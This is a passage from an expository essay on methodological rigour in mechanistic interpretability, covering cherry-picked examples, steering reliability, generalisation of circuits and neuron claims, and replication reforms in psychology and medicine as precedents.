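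The researchers did find some consistent directions. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, the word became either steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activity rose, in all four datasets. This would almost never happen by chance. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets rather than giving up on interpreting directions.

### The charge of cherry-picking

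In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper argued that cherry-picking was common in mechanistic interpretability, citing two papers by Olah and colleagues on image networks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Casper compared the striking images on its cover with random ones from a public collection, which were much harder to interpret. *Zoom In* (2020) presents a few groups of neurons as circuits. Casper objected that a large network contains a vast number of possible groups, and that the paper did not correct for the number available to choose from. He also complained that papers on simple tasks rarely explain why those tasks were chosen.

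Casper objected to building an argument out of one chosen example after another. He warned that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will develop methods that work well only in the best case. But he did not say the findings were false. He called the proposed explanations great hypotheses, noted that *Zoom In* itself admits such explanations may not generalise, and praised a follow-up study of curve-detecting neurons for leaving little room for doubt.

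Olah later conceded part of this. A paper he wrote with Bricken and colleagues says its evaluation was designed to avoid a weakness in the team's earlier work, which relied mostly on the strongest examples. In their 2024 essay, Olah and Jermyn still defended hand-picked examples as evidence that something exists. The two positions are compatible because researchers need a random sample to describe typical features, but not to show that a particular feature exists.

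*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) revived the criticism in a stronger form. It cites the BERT illusion among several failures and concludes that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The BERT study alone doesn't support a conclusion that broad, since it also found directions that kept their meaning.

### Ways to limit selection

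Bricken and colleagues describe the features in their case studies as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", then test whether other features are as clear. One author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid seeing only the strongest examples, he scored samples from 11 equal intervals of each one's activity, for a total of 412 intervals. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

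They also had Claude describe each feature and then predict its activity on unseen text. In a related test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers can browse all 4,096 features and sort them at random. The team excluded 460 features (11%) from these analyses because they were almost never active, so the results describe only the rest.

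Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues also combined selected and random examples. They illustrated features with texts from the 20 that activated each one most strongly but linked to random samples, and they stated that the first four features they introduced were not representative. They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test the descriptions, and the features again did better.

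| Practice | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of features | Showing only the clearest ones | Features removed before sampling |
| Examples from the whole activity range | Naming a feature from its top texts | Concepts absent from the dataset |
| Blind rating | Favouring the new method | Patterns that exist only in a rater's mind |
| Scoring descriptions on unseen text | Descriptions that fit only the examples behind them | Whether training produced the feature |
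| Browsable features | Hiding the unclear ones | Readers who look only at the suggested ones |
| Published failures | Mistaking successes for the norm | Failures the authors left out |

The fourth practice is weaker than it seemed in 2023, because Heap and colleagues later found that features from random networks can score about as well as features from trained networks.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have used these practices unevenly. Anthropic's attribution-graph papers present selected case studies, but they also describe failures in detail and report a success rate of about a quarter. Neuronpedia's *Steering* page lets users search a large public collection of features and try any of them on supported models. It also offers presets, which are selected examples. Some of the broadest recent testing has been in steering research, where a few vivid demonstrations had raised expectations.

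### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. In the accompanying paper, Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal activity, and the model identified itself as the bridge.

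The demonstration is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. The researchers named the feature from texts the model read, so they could not have known in advance that it would also make the model write about the bridge. The demonstration therefore establishes that intervening on the feature can have this effect.

Setting a feature to ten times its maximum activation doesn't show what the feature does at normal strength, because that level is far outside its range in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement says that replies to "most queries" mentioned the bridge, but gives no count. It also calls the intervention "a precise, surgical change", but gives no measurement of what else changed.

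Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported such measurements five months later, for 29 features of the same model related to social bias and politics. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and tested the model's general knowledge. The model kept most of its abilities between −5 and 5, but beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

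Even within the safe range, steering a feature often affected topics other than the one it was named for. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions were about as well targeted as steering.

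Some results were encouraging. For example, steering with a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of bias with little apparent loss of ability. But the study covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice tests. Anthropic concluded, far more cautiously than the word "surgical" would imply, that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

Public demonstrations improve on printed examples by letting visitors choose their own prompts. But the developer usually still chooses the feature and its strength, and can withdraw the demonstration. Golden Gate Claude was online for 24 hours. Goodfire promoted steering as a tool for engineers, but a February 2026 notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* says its demo interface has been deprecated. Researchers who want others to check a demonstration later need to publish the prompts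 and all the replies.

### How much steering varies

Researchers can also steer without an autoencoder, by calculating a direction from pairs of answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a common version of this method on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the model's activity with the wanted answer and with the unwanted one. The steering vector *v* is the average difference, and they add it to the activity *a* with a chosen strength λ:

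steered activity = a + λv

They tried seven strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted answers. "Steerability" is the slope of the line relating that difference to λ. Steering works as intended when the slope is positive and pushes the model the other way when it is negative.

Steering can have a positive average effect and still fail on many questions. If the slope is 2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%, the average is 0.8, and a demonstration could easily use only questions from the first group. Tan and colleagues found this kind of variation in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, across 40 datasets. Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and on several datasets these made up almost half.

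Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. On some datasets, the model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they calculated the vectors. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked when the instructions changed. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

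"Almost half" is the share of questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering pushes the model in the wrong direction. The shift may be too small to change the model's answer, so steering may cause a wrong choice on fewer questions.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that researchers can anticipate some of these failures before they steer a model. Across 36 datasets for the same Llama model, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions.

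*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, whereas the original studies had used a few. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

Results for autoencoder features depend heavily on who or what selects the features. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders come close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning and the benchmark's reference method, if researchers use labelled examples to select and name the features. Such selection is a legitimate part of a method as long as researchers describe it and test the chosen features on new cases.

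Researchers usually check activation steering for side effects on a few metrics they pick by hand, according to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). The paper instead measures how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours in three models, and finds that many of the effects are predictable.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) fixes the steering strength before the final tests so researchers can't adjust it to suit the results. Steering vectors clearly outperformed controls, including vectors calculated from shuffled labels, so the effect does not come only from disturbing the model. But steering could damage abilities the researchers had not set out to protect, and its effects did not always carry over from the tests to open-ended writing.

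### When a chosen example is enough

Templeton and colleagues say that they introduce their first four features only to show that interpretable features exist. A random sample would be a poor way to show this, because it might contain no clear case.

Hand-picked examples can also test a hypothesis if researchers choose them to try to disprove it. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that responded to a misspelled variable in Python code. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar errors in two other programming languages, and the feature responded to those too. To check whether it detected typing errors in general, they tried a misspelling in ordinary English, and it did not respond. It did respond to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. These few cases ruled out several explanations that a long list of top examples might have left open. The researchers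 add that they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of code error.

Examples are useful for teaching too, since a model that thinks it is a bridge explains steering faster than a table of slopes.

To interpret a hand-picked example, readers need to know how many candidates the researchers looked at, why they chose this one and what a random one looks like. If the example is a feature, readers also need to know which dataset and range of activation the researchers used to name it. If it shows steering, they need to know the steering strength, how many prompts were tried, how many worked and how the steering affected the model's other abilities. A caption for Golden Gate Claude could have covered most of this in two sentences: "We chose this feature because its meaning was unusually clear, and held it at ten times its normal maximum. The model mentioned the bridge in *x* of 200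 replies to random questions, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell by *y* points."

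## From small models and narrow prompts to general statements

A random sample of features can show what is typical of one model, but many interpretability titles refer to "language models" or "transformers" in general. Such general claims extend a finding to prompts, training runs, model families or sizes that the researchers did not test. Each extension needs its own evidence, because a circuit might handle every kind of sentence in one model and still be missing from a copy of that model trained from a different random start.

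| Extension | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| Other prompts | Try new sentence forms, including some on which the proposed mechanism should fail, and compare the results with the full model |
| Other training runs | Train the same design on the same data from several random starts, then repeat the analysis |
| Other model families | Repeat the analysis on models from several developers and report each family separately |
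| Larger models | Repeat the analysis at several sizes within one family, so that little else changes |

Joshi and colleagues borrow a term from causal inference, "transportability", for the question of when a finding carries over to new conditions.

### New sentences for the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm relies on discarding the repeated name, so it should fail if both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) created such prompts by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. In another set, Mary appears three times. They tested GPT-2 small and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, measuring faithfulness as the simple ratio of logit differences.

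| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 89.5% |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 128.5% |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 258.6% |

The full model's confidence in the answer fell, but the circuit's hardly did. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to how researchers test circuits. In the circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", because the ablation removes what they would get from other positions. That position always holds the wrong answer, so the ablation itself leads the circuit to avoid the wrong name. The full model also detects the second "Mary", which divides its attention between the two names.

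The researchers then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts. These contained every head in the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", which is a fair description of the heads. But a circuit with a faithfulness of 259% fails as an explanation of the model. The three-step algorithm also fails, since GPT-2 small still prefers the right name when the algorithm produces no answer.

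Even the original task may need more than one explanation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answers correctly, and the circuits cluster by sentence format. For example, when the recipient's name comes after the giver's, four heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair".

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

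A stricter test is to predict what a model will do with a new kind of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with 270 small transformers that they trained to judge whether strings of parentheses are valid. Two rules fitted all the training examples. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also have an earlier opening one to match. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the researchers kept strings like it out of the training data.

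Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the two rules give different answers, most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A few one-layer models instead classified each string by its first symbol, although they did not do this on familiar strings. High accuracy on familiar strings therefore did not indicate how a model would classify new ones.

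Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguish the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so the interpretation predicted behaviour. But when they ablated the heads, they found that some types worked against the nesting rule. An ablation's effect on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones.

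Many papers test a component by ablating it on one set of prompts. This result implies that the size of the effect, and perhaps even its direction, may differ on other prompts. It also shows that a pattern can help predict an outcome without causing it. However, Li and colleagues could establish the link only because they had hundreds of models to compare, which researchers who study a single commercial model do not have.

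### When an attention head's role does not transfer

Researchers often give an attention head a role, such as "selects addition", after showing that the model needs the head, that a probe can read the operation from it, and that restoring its activity repairs the damage from ablation. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) added a fourth requirement, that moving the head's activity into a prompt that asks for a different operation should make the model perform the original one.

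The study used three models with seven or eight billion parameters each and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The results below are for time problems in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Ablate the five selected heads | The right answer became about 6.5 times less probable, against at most 1.6 times on other kinds of prompt |
| Decodable | Read the task from the heads' activity | Task information was readable |
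| Reversible | Restore the leading head's activity while the model reads the prompt | 82% of the damage disappeared |
| Transferable | Move that head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition answer became 3.4 times as probable, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation had a larger effect, 3.8 times |

The control indicates that the patch more likely moved general information about the source prompt than addition itself. The last result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition if the control had not been run.

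A head can be necessary, decodable and reversible without holding an instruction such as "add". Later layers may depend on its output to track the prompt, so removing it harms the model's performance. Its activity differs between addition and subtraction prompts because the prompts differ, so a probe can distinguish them. Putting its own activity back into the same prompt returns the model close to its original state, whatever the head does. Transferring its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt is a harder test, because later layers must take the operation from that head while the rest of the prompt still calls for subtraction.

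Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that had the other three properties, and all eight failed to transfer cleanly. These failures are not all independent, because two of the sets include heads that are also listed separately. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

The method might also have missed a real transfer. As a check, Quirke used a direction already known to carry a task. The direction raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The prompts in the head tests also asked for the opposite task. Quirke therefore writes that the results do not prove that there is no transferable state. The title's "Not Transferable" omits this caveat, and "no clean transfer in the heads tested" would be closer to the evidence.

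### Other training runs

Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, changing only the random seed. All three runs learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a compact internal state that could switch the operation when moved. In that run, moving the state raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. A paper based on that run alone could have presented this state as how transformers choose an operation.

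Simpler components are more consistent. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The score for a head is its average attention from each token to the one before:

score = sum of attention from token *i* to token *i* − 1 / (number of tokens − 1)

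In all four model sizes, a head with a high score tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The location of these heads varied much more, especially between model sizes.

Trott used the highest-scoring head in each model, so the result shows that every run produces at least one such head, but not how many. Attention patterns also can't show what the heads contribute to the output. Still, the study supports claims about when these heads appear in Pythia models far better than claims about where they are. Trott argues that researchers who call two circuits "the same" should specify whether they mean the circuits' function, position, development, connections to other components or arrangement in the network's weights.

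### Other families and larger models

The best-known finding with broad support concerns induction heads, which continue repeated text. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for these heads in 34 models during training. The heads formed at about the same time as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. The researchers also proposed that induction heads are the main source of that ability in models of any size. As they said in the abstract, they had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models but mostly correlational evidence in larger ones. Trott notes that by 2025 researchers were disputing how directly induction heads are involved. The evidence that these heads exist in models of many sizes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for what they do in large models.

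An average over many models can also hide a family that behaves differently. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) compared disrupting a concept, such as negation, at the layer where it is easiest to distinguish from its opposite with disrupting it at a slightly later layer, where its direction has stopped changing. Across 26 models and 17 concepts, disrupting the later layer did more damage in 68.8% of cases. The figure was 73.7% for models with standard attention and 63.9% for models with a memory-saving variant, but only 44.1% for Google's Gemma models.

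*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests both new prompts and several model families. It looks for a small part of a model's activity, or "core", that determines the answer to the indirect object task in three GPT-2 models and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It finds the cores using 165 sentence frames and tests them on 27 new frames with 40 new names. With the core removed, a measure of how well the models distinguish the two possible answers fell to between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a random part of the activity left it at 1. These results are good evidence for a claim about one task in four model families.

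*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test on a large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard techniques worked and led them to a small set of important heads and feed-forward layers. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, that account explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

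Lieberum and colleagues showed that a method could work on a larger model, but the explanation it produced did not fully apply to other prompts. Much later work on large models also tests methods. In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether a technique that had worked on a one-layer model would work on a large one. It did, but this doesn't mean that Claude 3 Sonnet contains the same features or circuits as the small model.

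Later results at this scale have been mixed. Anthropic's attribution graphs explained only a minority of prompts well, and Méloux and colleagues found circuits to be less stable in Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Outsiders can't repeat most work on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, but they can look for the same effects in other models. In 2026 Anthropic published commentaries on one of its reports about Claude, and Neel Nanda's includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model.

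In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to decompose whole models and towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. This narrower aim still requires results to generalise, since a monitor developed for one version of Claude has to work on the next.

### The 2026 claims about neurons

Since about 2020, most researchers have believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is a large part of the reason for training sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that this belief was mostly wrong. Two papers in November supported parts of the argument: *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone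 and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic. Their main figures look alike but count different things.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | About 90% | "Neuron poles" with one main job | Qwen3-32B |
| Cammarata | 99–100% | Easily interpretable neurons in the last layer | A modified version of the image network InceptionV1 |
| Tigges and colleagues | 92.2% | The weakest neuron activations, whose removal raises loss by 2.9% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
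| Shone and Dunlap | About 1% or fewer | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | Open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and another when negative has two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at both poles, and many of those neurons would have two jobs in total. "One main job" also allows for small related offshoots. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one examines and on what counts as one thing, and advises against treating it as precise.

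The essay is labelled a "working hypothesis", and its 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. Its subtitle nevertheless refers to understanding most neurons "in models up to trillions of parameters". Cammarata reports similar results for such models, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to later work. 高 (2026) stretched the claim further in a news headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, announcing that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the 99% figure applies to one layer of one image network.

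Shone and Dunlap's 1% covers only cases where a neuron adds unrelated concepts to the model's output on the same occasion. One neuron in their examples adds "John" on two very different prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who sorted the neuron's inputs by topic might call these prompts unrelated, but the neuron adds the same name each time. A neuron could also add one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another without counting towards the 1%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) shortens the finding to "rarely" but keeps the qualifier "at once".

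Tigges and colleagues studied only one model, and the 90% figure comes from a different one. They conclude more cautiously that a majority of neurons in the model they studied have one role or one that clearly dominates. Within three weeks, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) had tested the claim about weak activations on 23 open models (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

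In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, or dense, models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, but a person tracing one prediction has more neurons to read. The group also notes that Tigges and colleagues' 92.2% leaves out a block of neurons that is always active. If that block is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

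By the end of November 2026, the evidence supported the claim that neurons in several open models are easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023, but it did not yet support a percentage for neural networks in general. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) observes that nobody outside the major companies knows whether the result holds for those companies' unreleased designs.

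### What small models can establish

Small models let researchers run the tests that general claims need. Trott analysed 36 Pythia models on a laptop, and Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers. Researchers can also check a small model in much finer detail. Anthropic had suspected that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were useless by-products of squeezing many features into limited space, but had no direct evidence. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model to examine individual connections and measure whether each one helped or harmed the model's predictions.

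One small model is enough to disprove a general rule. Li and colleagues' parentheses networks show that a head can predict a behaviour without supporting it, so researchers can't safely infer that a head in a larger model supports a behaviour just because it predicts it. A mathematical proof also applies to every network that meets its assumptions, not only those in an experiment.

A positive statement about how language models work needs evidence from more than one small model. Researchers should use the small model to make a specific prediction, test it on models of several sizes and families, and report where it fails. Trott argues that induction heads probably generalise well because tracking earlier tokens helps any model predict the next one. There is less reason to expect the same of a circuit from a network trained only to add numbers. Researchers who have studied a single model can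 still state which other models they expect to behave the same way and why. Psychologists call this a constraints-on-generality statement.

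## How psychology, medicine and brain imaging changed their reporting

Psychologists proposed constraints-on-generality statements when many of their field's published findings were failing in repeat experiments. Medical and brain-imaging researchers found similar problems in theirs. All three fields adopted new reporting rules, and researchers have since measured how well some of them worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites such reforms as precedents for interpretability, but neural networks differ from people in ways that affect which rules are useful.

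### Replication rates in psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Most replications had enough participants to detect effects as large as the original ones. Results were statistically significant (p-values of 0.05 or less) in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average correlation fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. A correlation of 0.403 means that one quantity predicts about 16% of the variation in another, while 0.197 means about 4%.

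The replication rate depends on the definition of success. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and The New York Times (2026) used that figure in its coverage of SCORE, a larger project.

For that project, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications gave a significant result with the original pattern for 49.3% of the papers and with the opposite pattern for another 9.7%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 measures of success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which is not an independent test.

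The rate for psychology was 49%, but this doesn't show that the field had improved since 2008. The estimate is based on only 58 papers, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and the papers came from a wider range of journals. Across all the disciplines, replication success did not change significantly with the year of publication.

### Why selected effects shrink

Some shrinkage is inevitable when researchers select their largest results, even if they do nothing wrong. Suppose a researcher measures nine components of a network. The true effect is 2 for three of them, 5 for another three and 8 for the last three. Each measurement is too low by 3, exactly right or too high by 3.

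| True effect | Measured 3 too low | Measured correctly | Measured 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The three largest measurements are 11, 8 and 8, which average 9. The true effects of those components are 8, 8 and 5, which average 7. If another researcher measures the same three components again, the new errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected average is 7. Picking the largest measurements found components with above-average effects, but it also favoured measurements that were too high.

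If both the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, a formula gives the size of the exaggeration:

expected true effect = average effect + s × (measured effect − average effect)

s = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

The formula also fits the table. Both variances are 6, so s is 0.5, and a measurement of 11 has an expected true effect of 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. With four times as many observations per component, the error variance falls to 1.5 and s rises to 0.8, which reduces the exaggeration.

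Journals make the same kind of selection when they prefer significant results. In a study with two groups of 20 people, the groups must differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true size. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, so they expected the effects to shrink somewhat.

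### Undisclosed choices

Researchers can also produce false positives by trying several analyses and reporting only one that gives a statistically significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this in *False-Positive Psychology* with a real experiment on 20 students. Their analysis indicated that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger than listening to another song did (p = 0.04). The analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of several choices the researchers could make after seeing the data.

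They then simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
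| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors. Authors would have to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, include at least 20 observations per group or justify a smaller number, and list every variable and condition. If they excluded data or adjusted for another variable, they would also have to report the result without the exclusion or adjustment.

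Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) looked at how articles in three journals had cited their earlier paper. Of the 23 articles that cited it for its disclosure rules, only four mentioned disclosing everything the rules required. The most commonly cited rule was also the most arbitrary, a minimum of 20 observations per group, which Simmons and colleagues now call "comically low". A sample of that size is too small to detect reliably that men weigh more than women. A minimum faithfulness score for circuits could similarly lead authors to meet the minimum and ignore the harder requirements.

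### Effect sizes, intervals and generality

The American Psychological Association's publication manual has long recommended reporting more than a p-value. The 2010 edition describes reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals as a minimum expectation for the association's journals. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible effects, so readers can see when a study is too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from a trivial one.

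A journal's policy can quickly change what authors report. In 2014 *Psychological Science* began encouraging estimation and awarding badges for open practices. David Giofrè and colleagues found that the share of its articles with confidence intervals rose from 28% in 2013 to 70% in 2015, while a comparison journal changed much less. Almost all the articles still relied on significance tests, so many authors may have added intervals without using them to interpret the results.

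Intervals do not help if a claim covers people or situations that the researchers never sampled. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, complained that few papers identify their target population, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one. They proposed that every empirical paper should name this population and justify it. For example, researchers who run a memory experiment on American students could state whether they expect the same result in older adults and whether they think the choice of word list matters.

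Such a statement is most useful when made before anyone tries to replicate the finding. The blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* describes researchers who make sweeping claims from narrow experiments and remember the limits only after a replication fails. Stating the limits beforehand makes that defence harder to use. But the statement doesn't test whether the authors' expectations are right, and they could write it so broadly that it excludes almost nothing.

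### Registered reports and preregistration

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

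The difference is large enough to suggest that registered reports prevent a good deal of selective reporting. However, researchers choose which studies to submit in this format, and many of those studies are replications of doubtful findings, so some of the difference probably arises because their hypotheses were less likely to be true.

Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. Positive results appeared in 69% of 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68% of 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116. Planning a study in detail may therefore improve its design even if it does little to stop selective reporting.

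*One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined p-values in 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Results that only just reach significance, which are less likely to replicate, became less common in every branch of psychology. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, written for the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 people to about 250.

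Larger samples probably explain part of this trend. Preregistration can't explain much of it, since only about 7% of psychology articles from 2022 had a preregistration. Stronger p-values are only indirect evidence that more of the findings in recent papers are true. Showing that would require new replications of those papers.

In a widely publicised 2023 paper, four laboratories reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used large samples, preregistration and open materials. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, promoted it as evidence that low replicability is "not inevitable". The journal retracted the paper in 2024, citing a lack of preregistration for the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper described them as preregistered.

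Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. She searched for the pilot studies' preregistrations and found only a handful. The retraction shows that the study's high replication rate can't be credited to the practices, though they may still work. It also shows that readers can put little trust in a claim of preregistration until someone compares the plan with the paper.

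### Reanalysing the same data

Disclosure shows what a researcher did, but not what result another reasonable analysis would have given. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis, the method Mahale applied to circuits, to answer that question. Another approach is to give the same data to several independent analysts.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study, and peers assessed whether the analyses were appropriate. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

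Effect sizes were much less stable. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. A conclusion such as "the treatment helps" can therefore be fairly safe even if the published effect size is unreliable. Similarly, researchers studying a circuit may agree that a group of attention heads matters and still get very different faithfulness scores.

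### Selective reporting in medicine

Drug companies must submit trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval, whether or not a journal publishes them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
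| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The published effect sizes were also 32% larger overall than the FDA's. The drugs still did better than placebo in the complete data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect.

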